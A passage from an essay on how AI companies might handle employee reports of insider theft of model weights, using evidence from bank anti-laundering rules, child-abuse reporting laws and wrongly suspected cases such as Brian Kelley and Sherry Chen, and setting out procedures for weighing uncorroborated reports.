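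Reports become useless when the bank reports everything, because the government can no longer tell which transactions worry the bank. Only 1% of the reported transactions are then laundering, which is what the government would have expected without any reports. When the bank reports only high signals, the figure is about 8.3%, so the government knows where to concentrate.

In Takáts's model, raising fines therefore helps at first and then does harm. If fines are very low, the bank doesn't monitor transactions. With moderate fines, it monitors them and reports only those that look suspicious, and prosecutions rise. With very high fines, it reports everything, and the chance of prosecution falls back to where it was when the bank reported nothing. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank pays to monitor transactions and file reports from which the government learns nothing.

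The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government has more reason to investigate a more harmful crime on its own, which makes it more likely to catch a bank that stayed silent. If the fine stays the same, the bank faces a higher expected penalty for silence and may start reporting everything. Managers at an AI company might want to punish silence more harshly as the model weights become more valuable. But if they have also hired more investigators, staff who stay silent are already more likely to be caught, and a harsher penalty could produce more empty reports.

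Takáts suggested lower fines, a period in which regulators would not fine banks with good reporting records, and a fee for each report. The fee would make banks consider how each additional report makes the others less useful, and the government could return the money to the industry. An AI company is unlikely to charge staff for reporting a colleague, but requiring a specific written account would have a similar effect because it takes more effort than ticking a box. That requirement might also discourage a nervous witness who has seen something serious.

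#### How well the model fits employees

Dismissing employees for failing to report works much like the penalty in the model, and it also pushes cautious employees to report almost everyone. But this outcome is less likely with employees than with banks, for two reasons. Employees can say what they saw and how sure they are, so a security team can still sort their reports when there are too many, whereas the dilution in the model depends on reports that all look alike. Employees may also feel loyal to the colleague or fear retaliation, which would deter them from reporting far more than filling in a form deters a bank. Jack Teixeira's colleagues stayed silent even though the rules allowed punishment. A moderate penalty might therefore improve reporting in a reluctant workforce, if staff believe the company will use it.

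#### Evidence from banks

The US figures broadly fit the model. Takáts cited a sixfold rise in fines and restitution for money laundering between 1996 and 2001. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,400 a year from 1997 to 2000 and about 44,500 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, complained in 2005 that banks were increasingly filing them to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

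These trends don't show that the additional reports caused the decline. Takáts described the evidence as scattered. The data cover one country over a few years, during which the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed what investigators worked on. The prosecution figures count only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so they leave out cases in which a report helped to convict someone of a more serious crime.

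Official pressure had a better result in a study of Italian banks. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the change in reporting at banks after an inspection with the change at other banks over the same period. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed the inspection with some form of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

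This is stronger evidence than the US trends because it uses a comparison group. It is also compatible with Takáts's model, in which more pressure improves reporting until the penalty becomes excessive. Italian banks may not have reached that point. Inspectors can also show a bank what it has missed, which a fine for failing to report can't do. An AI company could copy this by reviewing old cases with its staff. But banks employ specialists who assess transactions every day, while most engineers would have to decide whether to report a colleague only a few times in their careers, so they would have far less opportunity to learn from feedback.

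### Wider duties to report child abuse

All US states require professionals who work with children, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected abuse. Some extend the duty to every adult. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared 15 states and territories that had this universal duty with 30 that did not, using data on 204,414 children reported as physically abused in 2013.

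Places with a universal duty did not differ significantly from other places in how many reports they received or confirmed per child. People without professional training made about 20% of reports under a universal duty and 14% elsewhere. Investigators confirmed 11.9% of reports in places with a universal duty and 13.9% elsewhere. After Ho and colleagues adjusted for differences between the children and their families, a report was still less likely to be confirmed under a universal duty. The reduction was almost twice as large for reports from members of the public as for reports from professionals.

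Comparing states in a single year can't show what happens when one state changes its law. Confirmation rates ranged from below 2% in Wyoming and New Hampshire to about 71% in Missouri, so officials clearly did not all apply the same standard. The data also include only reports that the authorities chose to investigate, so the study would have missed any calls that a universal duty produced but staff dismissed immediately.

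*State Child Welfare Policies and the Measurement of Child Maltreatment* (Day, Tach and Mihalec-Adkins, 2021) addressed part of this problem by following states from 2005 to 2018 as their policies changed. It estimated that a state received 32% more reports if it added new groups of mandatory reporters, handled all reports centrally and hired more staff. Adding mandatory reporters accounted for an increase of 8–9%, with no change in the number of reports that investigators substantiated. Broadening the definition of maltreatment, which is closer to lowering a threshold, was associated with about 5% more reports and fewer substantiated ones.

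Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) examined all types of maltreatment in data from 2019. It, however, found no overall relationship between universal duties and the chance that investigators substantiated a report. Universal duties may therefore make reports of physical abuse less accurate without having the same effect on reports in general, but neither result suggests that they make reports more accurate.

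A September 2026 study, however, found more repeat maltreatment where reporting duties were weakest. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine State Child Maltreatment Policies* (Luo, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) grouped 52 US jurisdictions by their policies. In the six with the weakest reporting requirements and penalties, about 1.7 children per 1,000 suffered confirmed maltreatment again, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 in the other groups. Strong duties might help agencies intervene before abuse recurs, but the study covers a single year, the groups differed in many policies at once, and an agency that confirms more cases will also record more repeat cases. Luo and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not establish cause.

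#### What happened in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's child abuse reporting law is the closest parallel to a low-threshold duty with a heavy penalty. In 2014 the state required more professionals to report, broadened the definition of abuse and increased the criminal penalties for failing to report. Unfounded reports overwhelmed child protection agencies, according to an NBC News and ProPublica investigation, which found no proof that the changes had prevented the most serious abuse. Raz's *Preventing Child Abuse* describes long waits and unanswered calls at Philadelphia's reporting hotline, where a caller with urgent information could have been waiting behind people who were reporting only to be safe.

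The new law followed the child sexual abuse scandal at Penn State University, which may have made people more willing to report regardless of the rules. Its three main changes also took effect together, so we can't tell from this case how much of the increase in reports came from the penalty and how much from the wider definition.

Texas and Arkansas made reporting harder shortly before October 2023, when they stopped accepting anonymous reports of child maltreatment. Referrals then fell by about 6% in Texas and 10% in Arkansas, according to figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). Having to give a name works somewhat like Takáts's reporting fee. The totals don't show whether the missing reports contained nothing useful or came from frightened people who knew something important. Critics of the bans cite research as evidence that anonymous reports save children's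 lives.

#### How much carries over to a company

Child abuse is far more common than theft by insiders. Investigators confirmed about 13% of the reports in Ho and colleagues' data, roughly eleven times the precision of the low-threshold duty in the company example. Child abuse investigators see enough real cases to learn what a useful report looks like. A company with four insiders, or none, would have almost no real cases to learn from.

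Universal duties also mainly change who must report, not how strong the grounds must be. They bring in neighbours and relatives with no training, whereas a company could train all 4,000 of its staff and remind them regularly. The public may not know about the duty. *A statewide study of the public's knowledge of child abuse reporting laws* (2016), a telephone survey of 509 adults in a state with a universal duty, found that their understanding was mixed. A duty that every employee has to acknowledge in writing could change behaviour more, and might produce both more useful reports and more empty ones.

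The lesson about capacity carries over better, because it doesn't depend on what people are reporting. A hotline with too few staff will miss urgent calls whether they concern a child or a copied file. A company can also measure this part of the problem. It may never catch enough insiders to calculate what share of them its staff report, but within a year it would know how many people staff had named, how many enquiries had come to nothing and how long each report had waited.

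## What does a wrong suspicion cost?

Suspecting the wrong employee can harm that person, delay the search for the real insider, make it harder for the company to recruit and keep staff, and make other employees less willing to talk. The best evidence is of harm to the people suspected, because the US government has publicly cleared or compensated a few of them. These are extreme cases, and most enquiries into innocent staff presumably end after a few questions.

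### Brian Kelley and the search that missed Hanssen

Kelley was an undercover CIA officer and one of the agency's best spy-catchers. He broke the case of Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow, but someone warned the Russians and Bloch got away. According to The Washington Times (2011), the FBI theorised that only Kelley could have given the warning. After Aldrich Ames was arrested in 1994, the FBI began looking for a second spy. CBS News reported that the Bloch leak, more than anything else, seemed to implicate Kelley.

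Kelley knew about the Bloch case, but so did Robert Hanssen, who had betrayed it to the KGB. Knowing a secret makes someone a possible source of a leak, but doesn't distinguish them from anyone else who knew it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI often could not establish which of its own employees had had access to a sensitive operation, so it was badly placed to list all the possible sources.

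The inspector general thought the initial choice of Kelley as lead suspect was understandable. But the FBI became convinced that he was a spy even though a long investigation produced no conclusive evidence against him. The inspector general blamed this partly on Kelley's ambiguous and sometimes suspicious behaviour, and partly on the investigators' belief that they had picked him by an objective, scientific process.

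According to accounts published after Hanssen's arrest, FBI agents who searched Kelley's home mistook a marked map of his jogging route for a map of places to leave documents. He passed a polygraph test. When an undercover agent posing as a Russian contact came to his door and offered him an escape plan, he reported the visit to the CIA. A loyal officer would be more likely than a spy to do this, but neither result changed the investigators' minds. Testing him was pointless if no result could have changed how suspicious they were.

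In August 1999, FBI agents took Kelley into an interrogation room and accused him of working for Moscow. According to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*, he remembered them saying, "We know who you are. We know what you've been doing." The CIA suspended him during the investigation and later reinstated him.

The FBI's certainty also damaged the search. It never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting that the spy might work there. In spring 1999, Hanssen found documents about the investigation in the FBI's computer system, learned Kelley's name within a day, and decided to warn the KGB. The inspector general concluded that this discovery, along with Hanssen's debts, led him to start spying again that year. Over the next two years he gave Moscow information about some of the FBI's most important sources.

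Hanssen had repeatedly searched the same system for his own name and address. An audit of his searches would have flagged him for investigation, but the FBI reviewed these records only after an allegation of wrongdoing. Although several senior managers had serious doubts about the case against Kelley, the FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that treated his guilt as certain. It also withheld crucial information about the weaknesses in its case. Prosecutors were still reviewing the report when the FBI identified Hanssen.

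It is hard to say how much sooner the FBI would have caught Hanssen if it had dropped Kelley as a suspect. Apart from one failed approach to the Russians in 1993, Hanssen was inactive from the end of 1991 until 1999, so investigators would have had to rely on old traces such as his bank deposits.

### Sherry Chen and the questions about dams

Chen built computer models of the Ohio River for the US National Weather Service. She was born in China and became a US citizen in 1997. The fullest account of how she came under suspicion is *Xiafen Chen v. Department of Commerce* (2018), in which an administrative judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board ruled on her later dismissal.

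When Chen was visiting family in Beijing in April 2012, a nephew asked her to speak to a former classmate of hers, Jiao Yong, about a relative's contract dispute. Jiao had become a vice-minister for water resources. They met for 15 to 20 minutes, and towards the end he asked how US governments share the cost of repairing dams and what the country's total water volume was. Chen was embarrassed not to know the total volume and promised to look for it.

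Back in Ohio, Chen took the questions to her supervisor, saying only that "some one" had asked her, and sent Jiao links to public websites. She also telephoned Deborah Lee, a water-management director at the Army Corps of Engineers, which runs many federal dams. Lee, who knew Chen through work but belonged to a different agency, then emailed her own division's security officer.

| What Lee wrote | What emerged later |
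|---|---|
| Chen was "a US citizen, but a Chinese national" | Lee testified that she had meant a naturalised citizen |
| Chinese colleagues had asked Chen to collect information on how federal reservoirs are authorised, designed and built | Jiao had asked about repair costs and water volume |
| Chen wanted to know whether the dams' operating manuals were available, and asked for a list of storage capacities | Everything she sent Jiao was public |
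| She had once requested detailed dam designs, "ostensibly" for modelling, which Lee thought she didn't need | Her job was to model the river |
| A foreign interest might be trying to collect all the manuals | Chen had told Jiao that the national dam database was closed to people outside the government |

Lee's email explained how she knew about the request and acknowledged that the manuals were not secret. It also described behaviour that many reporting rules cover. Even PERSEREC's short list includes requests for information outside official channels, so a narrow duty can still produce a wrong suspicion. The email's main weaknesses were that it got Chen's nationality wrong and guessed at a foreign collection effort, which went well beyond what Chen had told Lee.

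Investigators at the Commerce Department, the Weather Service's parent, reviewed Chen's work email. In June 2013, more than a year after Lee's message, two agents interviewed Chen for about seven hours. Her use of a restricted part of the dam database became central to the case. A co-worker, Ray Davis, kept the password in an office binder so anyone could use it in an emergency. He emailed the password to Chen and sat beside her while they looked at the database and downloaded a file on Ohio's dams, which her model covered.

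The agents interviewed Davis about the password and about Chen's reasons for needing the data, but decided the interview was not material and left it out of the file, which the judge called "puzzling and unfortunate". The officials who decided whether to dismiss Chen therefore never saw the interview.

In October 2014, a grand jury indicted Chen on two counts of unauthorised access to the database and two of lying to federal agents, but not on espionage. Agents arrested her at her office. The Justice Department dropped the case the following March, but Chen's employer dismissed her a year later over the database, her answers to the agents, and some data she had sent a former colleague for an academic paper. Davis received a letter of reprimand for emailing the password.

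In April 2018, the judge reduced Chen's dismissal to a 15-day suspension. The ruling did not clear her of all misconduct, but a 15-day suspension is a penalty for an office infraction. The department planned to appeal, according to Government Executive's *Merit Board Judge Reinstates Commerce Scientist Accused of Spying* (2018). Chen signed a settlement that ended the dispute in November 2022, more than ten years after Lee's email. She received $550,000 and an annuity worth $1.25 million over ten years, according to the ACLU's *Sherry Chen v. United States*.

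Chen's law firm, Cooley (2022), said the department's internal security unit had investigated her as part of a broad pattern of discrimination against Chinese Americans. The settlement does not prove that claim, but it does show that a short email can lead to a large payout when investigators omit evidence that favours the suspect.

### James Angleton's hunt for moles

Angleton ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974. His search for moles, or Soviet agents inside the agency, began with a real lead. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, told the CIA about a Soviet agent called Sasha who had worked for the CIA in Germany. Golitsyn remembered a Polish-sounding surname that began with K and ended in "ski". When he was shown a list of Slavic names, he picked the birth name of Peter Karlow, a CIA officer (Royden, 2011, *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn,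 and the "Monster Plot"*).

The FBI investigated Karlow and concluded in 1963 that he was not Sasha. The CIA pressured him to resign anyway, reportedly at Angleton's urging. A year later, more information from Golitsyn led to Igor Orlov, who had worked for the CIA in Munich under the name Kopatskiy. Orlov was Sasha, but he had stopped working for the agency in 1961, before it forced Karlow out.

Golitsyn had at first said he knew of no other mole in the CIA. In October 1964 he named five people and said there might be 30. Except in Orlov's case, he based his accusations on CIA files, which Angleton had helped him obtain, and on theories about how the KGB worked. The FBI joined the investigation that November and left within three months.

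One of the five was Richard Kovich, who recruited and handled Soviet sources. Nobody found evidence against him, and the FBI saw no basis for an investigation, but Angleton's accusations froze his career. According to Deseret News' *20-Year Search for CIA Moles Was Shattering*, journalist David Wise estimated that the hunt damaged or destroyed the careers of more than 120 people. Royden, writing in the CIA's own journal, says only that scores of officers had their files reviewed, a much milder harm.

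Congress eventually passed a law, nicknamed the "Mole Relief Act", to compensate victims. Karlow received close to $500,000 more than 25 years after he resigned, according to The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016). Kovich's family also received compensation.

The CIA lost intelligence too. Angleton believed that moles would expose any Soviet citizen the agency recruited, so he treated nearly every source as a KGB plant. Veterans told Royden's sources that this paralysed operations against the Soviet Union. Robarge (2009), in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, is more cautious and says nobody has fully demonstrated that Angleton shut these operations down for years. Both historians agree he did serious harm.

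The clearest example is Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964. The CIA kept him isolated for more than three years while it tried to make him confess to being a plant. His first polygraph examiner later said someone had told him beforehand that Nosenko was a fake. In 1968 the CIA's Office of Security concluded that Nosenko was genuine. It credited him with information on about 2,000 KGB officers and 300 KGB agents or contacts.

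Angleton's theory lasted because he could explain away any evidence against it. If another Soviet source confirmed Nosenko's story, he took that source for a plant too. He also had great authority and worked in such secrecy that few colleagues could challenge him. Robarge thinks Angleton was right to presume that the Soviets had penetrated the CIA, given their success against other Western services. His mistake was to keep pursuing particular people after investigators had cleared them.

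### The China Initiative and Chinese American scientists

Wrong suspicions can also affect people nobody has accused. In autumn 2018, the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage and other threats from China, including at universities. The department charged about two dozen academics, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Several prosecutions failed, including the case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

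The department ended the programme on 23 February 2022 and replaced it with a broader strategy against threats from foreign states. Thorp (2022) argued in *The China Initiative must end* that the Initiative had turned up too little illegal activity to justify the distress and expense. Thorp edits the journal *Science*, so he was speaking for the researchers under scrutiny. Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general who announced the change, said the Initiative had created a harmful perception of bias, but that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work.

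Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent online between December 2021 and March 2022, just as the programme was ending. They asked about safety, research, grants and plans to leave. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Reverse Brain Drain* summarises the results:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42% were afraid to conduct research;
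- 61% had considered leaving the United States;
- 45% of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more, most often because they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms;
- 89% still wanted to contribute to US leadership in science.

These percentages probably overstate the fear among Chinese American scientists generally. The survey used a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could easily reach. The 2022 preprint of *Caught in the Crossfire* warned that this could exaggerate the results, since worried scientists had more reason to respond. Respondents also had reasons besides government investigations for feeling unsafe. While 67% chose the investigations, 65% chose anti-Asian hate and violence.

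Xie and colleagues also counted departures, meaning scientists with Chinese surnames who began publishing in the United States and later listed a foreign affiliation. Annual departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. Departures increased by 75% after the Initiative began. If the 75% compares 2021 with 2018, departures had been growing by about 7% a year before the Initiative, and at that rate they would have risen by only about 21% over the next three years.

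Something therefore seems to have sped up the departures, but the Initiative coincided with the pandemic and rising research spending in China. The count also ends in 2021, so it can't show whether fewer scientists left after the Initiative ended.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. It found that scientists who had previously collaborated with China published less in the life sciences afterwards, and that their publications had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed said the investigations had harmed their research, and two had lost NIH funding for several years. The NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created a difficult climate for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

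### Foreign staff at AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China, according to the *Wall Street Journal* account in Mint. Some officials in the Trump administration regard Chinese staff as a security weakness and allege that some pass secrets to Beijing. A company that acted on this view could lose researchers, and what they know, to competitors or to China.

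The officials' concern has some basis. China's 2017 intelligence law requires its citizens to support state intelligence work, and a government can threaten relatives who still live under its control. States also seek out emigrants in useful jobs. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, arranged for an engineer of Chinese origin at GE Aviation to be invited to give a talk in China, and later asked him for technical information. But the engineer helped the FBI lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. A US jury convicted Xu in 2021.

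Nationality would have been only a partial guide to suspects in the Saudi operation at Twitter. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen and former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia by passing on private information about its critics. Prosecutors also charged a Saudi colleague, Ali Alzabarah, who had left the United States before they could arrest him.

Even if foreign pressure makes theft more common in some groups, nationality is weak evidence about an individual. The imaginary company described earlier has 4,000 staff, including four malicious insiders. If 1,000 staff come from countries that pressure their citizens abroad, and two of the four insiders are among them, insiders are three times as common in this group as among other staff, but 998 of its 1,000 members are innocent. Belonging to the group has a likelihood ratio of only about 2, compared with the 150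 assumed for reports under a narrow duty. Investigating the whole group would take the company's team 20 years and miss the other two insiders.

### What US employment law forbids

Three US federal laws against discrimination matter most here. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by race or national origin (where a person or their ancestors came from). It protects both citizens and foreigners working in the United States. The Immigration and Nationality Act restricts discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and dismissal, but protects only citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents. An 1866 civil rights law, now known as Section 1981, bars racial discrimination in contracts, including employment contracts, and some courts also apply it to discrimination against non-citizens.

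| What the company does | General position |
|---|---|
| Refuses to hire, dismisses or withholds promotion from someone because they or their family come from China | Unlawful |
| Suspends staff of Chinese origin on reports it would ignore about others | Unlawful |
| Hires only US citizens and turns away refugees or protected permanent residents | Unlawful, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it |
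| Rejects applicants because they hold temporary work visas | The immigration law does not forbid it, but Section 1981 might; unlawful if it is a cover for discrimination by origin |
| Checks whether an employee needs an export licence to see controlled technology | Lawful, and sometimes necessary |
| Requires everyone with access to model weights to declare approaches by foreign officials | Generally lawful if it applies the rule equally |

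Title VII has an exception for jobs with national security requirements set under a statute or presidential order, if the person has not met those requirements. A company's own worry about espionage does not trigger the exception. Export rules can require a licence before some foreign employees see certain technology, but they don't entitle an employer to exclude a whole nationality from unrelated work.

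A rule that never mentions nationality can still break Title VII if it harms one group much more than others and the employer cannot show that the job requires it. A company that copied the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule about relatives in particular countries would take this risk. A company could also face a claim if it dismissed someone on a colleague's prejudiced report without checking it, because some courts hold negligent employers responsible for a co-worker's bias.

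### Which costs have been measured?

| Cost | Documented or measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| To the person | Arrest, lost jobs and compensation in a few cases | How often an enquiry does lasting harm |
| To the search for the insider | The FBI's failure to examine its own staff while it pursued Kelley | How much sooner it would have caught Hanssen |
| To recruitment | Scientists' departures, publications and stated plans | How much the investigations caused, and whether AI researchers would react similarly |
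| To willingness to speak | Scientists' fear that others might report them | How much staff stop saying, and what employers miss as a result |

Compensation is only part of the cost of a wrong suspicion. Chen's settlement was worth about $1.8 million, which is small beside the cost of training a frontier model, so a company that counted only compensation might decide it could afford several such mistakes to prevent one theft. It would be ignoring the other three costs. It would also be assuming that pursuing the wrong person makes catching a thief more likely, but in Kelley's case it helped the real spy by alerting him to the search.

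The effect on what staff say could be the most serious one for a reporting scheme, but it has the least direct evidence. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, one reason 31% gave for feeling unsafe was that others might report what they said or did to the US or Chinese government. The survey doesn't show how many people kept quiet because of this fear.

Chen's case suggests how the silence could develop. Lee knew about the trip to China and the request for information because Chen had told her. A researcher who hears what followed may decide to say less. The company would lose most if employees with relatives abroad went quiet, because they are often the only people who can tell it about foreign pressure. It could roughly gauge the damage by surveying staff anonymously, before and after introducing a reporting duty, on whether they would tell the security team about an approach by a foreign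 official.

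## How should an uncorroborated report be handled?

An uncorroborated report rests on one person's word, with no record, log or independent witness to support it yet. Nearly all such reports may concern innocent people, but the warnings about the spies Montes, Ames and Hanssen also began as uncorroborated reports. A company has to check each report quickly enough to stop a theft, without harming someone who has done nothing wrong.

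Official advice covers much of this. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) collects practices from the programmes that US agencies set up under President Obama's 2011 order. It doesn't measure which practices catch insiders, so it shows what is workable more than what succeeds. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 insider cases held at Carnegie Mellon University. In the UK, the National Protective Security Authority's *Ongoing Personnel Security* refers employers to a separate guide on investigating employees of concern.

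Suppose a researcher at an AI company writes to the security team about an engineer who has access to the model weights. She says he has come into money, keeps asking where the company stores its backups, and is probably selling secrets.

### Separating what the reporter saw from what she concluded

The security team should first ask the researcher how she knows each of these things, and write down her answers separately.

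| What she wrote | How she knows |
|---|---|
| He has come into money | She saw him drive a new car twice |
| He keeps asking about backups | She heard him ask once, and a teammate told her about another time |
| He is probably selling secrets | She concluded this from the rest |

The allegation now looks much weaker, but the team can still look into the question about backups, which was reported first-hand and concerns the weights. The question may have an ordinary explanation in the engineer's work. Deborah Lee's email about Sherry Chen mixed observation with guesswork, which made it harder to see how little Lee knew.

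The National Insider Threat Task Force wants programmes to specify in writing what they record about each enquiry and in what format. Its chapter on analysis and response doesn't mention separating observations from conclusions, so a company would have to add that separation to its own form.

### Grading the source and the content

Intelligence services have long graded information using the Admiralty code, which gives a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the content. NATO forces still use it.

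| Letter | Source | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Grading the source and the claim separately is useful because an honest person can repeat a false rumour and an unreliable one can tell the truth. A respected manager who passes on unlikely gossip might rate B5. The researcher has never reported anyone before, so she gets an F, which means only that the team has no record to judge her by. Her account of the backup question might rate 3, and her claim about selling secrets 6. No uncorroborated report can rate 1, because that grade requires independent confirmation.

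The Admiralty code's letter grade for source reliability is less useful at a company than in an intelligence service. An intelligence officer may receive dozens of reports from one agent and learn how often the agent is right. Few employees will report more than one colleague in their careers, so nearly all of them would rate F, meaning their reliability can't be judged. A company would learn more by recording how close the reporter was to the event. The code can help a team decide what to check first, but it gives no probabilities and so can't supply a likelihood ratio.

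The task force's chapter on analysis and response includes no grading scale. A company that wants one has to borrow it from intelligence work.

### Grudges, rumours and false reports

The team should ask the researcher how she gets on with the engineer, whether they are competing for a post, and whom she has talked to about him. Her answers may show that another report has the same origin. Questioning the teammate would be a better test, but one more person would then know that the engineer is under suspicion, so at this stage the team should rely on her answers and any earlier reports.

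A report from a colleague with a grudge is weaker evidence, but it may still be true. In the earlier example, colleagues reported 60% of insiders and 5% of innocent staff in a year. If grudges doubled the rate for innocent staff to 10%, the chance that a reported person was guilty would fall from 1.2% to 0.6%. The team might then check such a report after others, but it should not discard a specific claim that it could confirm or rule out from the logs in an hour.

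Gardner and colleagues warn that unscrupulous people may use an insider-threat programme to make false accusations or hide wrongdoing by the programme's own members. A thief could also report an innocent colleague to keep investigators busy. The company therefore needs a second route for reports about the security team, and should use logs from a system that neither the reporter nor the accused can edit.

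The company should punish only reports that the reporter knew to be false. If it also punished honest mistakes, cautious staff with a duty to report would risk a penalty whether they spoke or stayed silent.

### Quiet checks of existing records

The investigator should check records the company already holds before speaking to the engineer or anyone around him. Gardner and colleagues write that an allegation "can never be fully retracted", because those who know about it will remember it even if investigators clear the suspect.

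One suggestion is for investigators to request more logs than they need. To look at one accountant, for example, they would ask for the login records of the whole accounting department and another team, then pick out the relevant lines. The person who supplies the logs can't tell whom the investigators suspect, and regular random audits make such requests look ordinary. This exposes more people's records to the investigators, who should delete whatever they don't need.

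It makes sense to look for an innocent explanation first. The task force notes that basic personnel information, such as someone's job, can explain apparently odd conduct and make an investigation unnecessary. If the engineer joined the backup project last month, the matter can end there. Otherwise, the investigator can compare his use of the weights with his assigned tasks, then look at outgoing transfers. The investigator should not look at private messages, medical records or bank accounts at this point. The task force similarly recommends progressively higher standards for acquiring more intrusive information.

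Logs sometimes provide very strong evidence. Gardner and colleagues describe a research chemist who opened more than 15,000 documents and 20,000 abstracts in the four months before he left for another company. His employer discovered only after he resigned that he had downloaded 15 times as much as the next-highest user, and that the material had nothing to do with his research. A colleague's report could have prompted the same comparison before he left.

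The investigator should write down the question before opening the logs, because almost anyone's records contain something odd. If an investigator ran 20 unrelated checks on an innocent person, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

NPSA's campaign *It's OK to Say* lists speaking directly to the person, if safe and appropriate, as one way to act on a concern. This could work well with a colleague who seems unhappy or short of money. But if a colleague is stealing weights, asking about it could prompt them to finish copying the weights or delete the evidence.

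### Deciding together, by a deadline

Security, legal and personnel staff should decide together what action the records justify. Security staff know how a theft might work, lawyers know what the company may do, and personnel staff may know whether the colleague has a new assignment or an old dispute with the reporter. The task force recommends a similar mix, plus privacy and whistleblower-protection officials, for the group that sets up a programme. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Framework* also calls for specialist advice from across the business. Gardner and colleagues would let many departments contribute information but let only a small core team see all of it.

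Gardner and colleagues want a timeline for every action and a formal procedure for ending a case. The task force says most US programmes set time limits, but its guide doesn't recommend a number of days. An AI company might allow two working days to check the logs of anyone with access to the weights, and 30 days to reach a decision. A manager outside the team would have to approve any extension in writing. Each case also needs a deputy investigator, so that it doesn't stop when the investigator leaves for a training course, as the Ames enquiry did.

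In urgent cases, the security team could be allowed to limit someone's access for 72 hours without waiting for a meeting. The limit would then lapse unless legal and personnel staff agreed to extend it.

### Closing the file and telling the reporter

Most enquiries will find nothing. Deleting the report immediately would protect the engineer, but the DIA's record of the first report about Montes became useful more than four years later. Keeping every report would leave many innocent staff with a file. If colleagues report 5% of them each year, as in the low-threshold example, more than a fifth of those who stay for five years will have one. If managers could read these files, many of those staff could miss a promotion because of an old suspicion.

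The company can keep the file searchable, but it should stay out of the engineer's personnel record and have no effect on his pay or projects. Only the core team should be able to open it, and only when a new report or alert concerns him. The file should record what the check covered and found, including anything in his favour. Gardner and colleagues suggest that personnel staff could draw up a watch list of people whose logs deserve review, but a closed report should not put anyone on it.

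The task force describes a safeguard in which programmes delete sensitive information after a fixed period unless they have established that it relates to an insider threat. Senior officials may have to approve keeping it longer. Federal rules set retention periods for agencies, but a private company must choose its own. A two-year limit would have deleted the Montes report before investigators needed it, while a five-year limit would have kept it, along with far more records about innocent people.

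The team should acknowledge the researcher's report within a day or two and send her another message by the deadline for a decision. Co-workers in PERSEREC's focus groups wanted at least a confirmation. In the second message, the team can always say that it has handled the report under its normal procedure and would like to hear about anything new. If the wording varied with the outcome, she could work out what the team had found. The team should also ask her not to investigate the engineer herself.

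The response chapter of the task force's guidance describes feedback to the programme's own staff but omits feedback to the employee who made the report. Elsewhere, the guidance requires a secure electronic channel that nobody outside the programme can read, though the channel need not be anonymous.

### How new evidence changes the chance of guilt

In the earlier example, a person reported under the low-threshold duty had a 1.2% chance of being an insider. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The ratios in the table are assumptions. The second and third rows show alternative results of the same log check, and the last row adds further evidence to the third.

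| Evidence about the engineer | Likelihood ratio | Chance that he is an insider | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report alone | Already included | 1.2% | A quiet check of existing records |
| His access records are normal | 0.3 | 0.4% | Closing the file |
| He has opened the weights in unusual ways | 20 | 19% | A short, reversible limit on access and a fuller enquiry |
| He also has undisclosed work for a foreign company | 15 | 78% | Suspending all access and referring the case to the police |

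To get from 1.2% to 19%, the team multiplies odds of 0.012 by 20, which gives odds of 0.24, then divides 0.24 by 1.24 to convert the odds to a probability. Multiplying the odds of 0.24 by 15 gives odds of 3.6, or a probability of about 78%.

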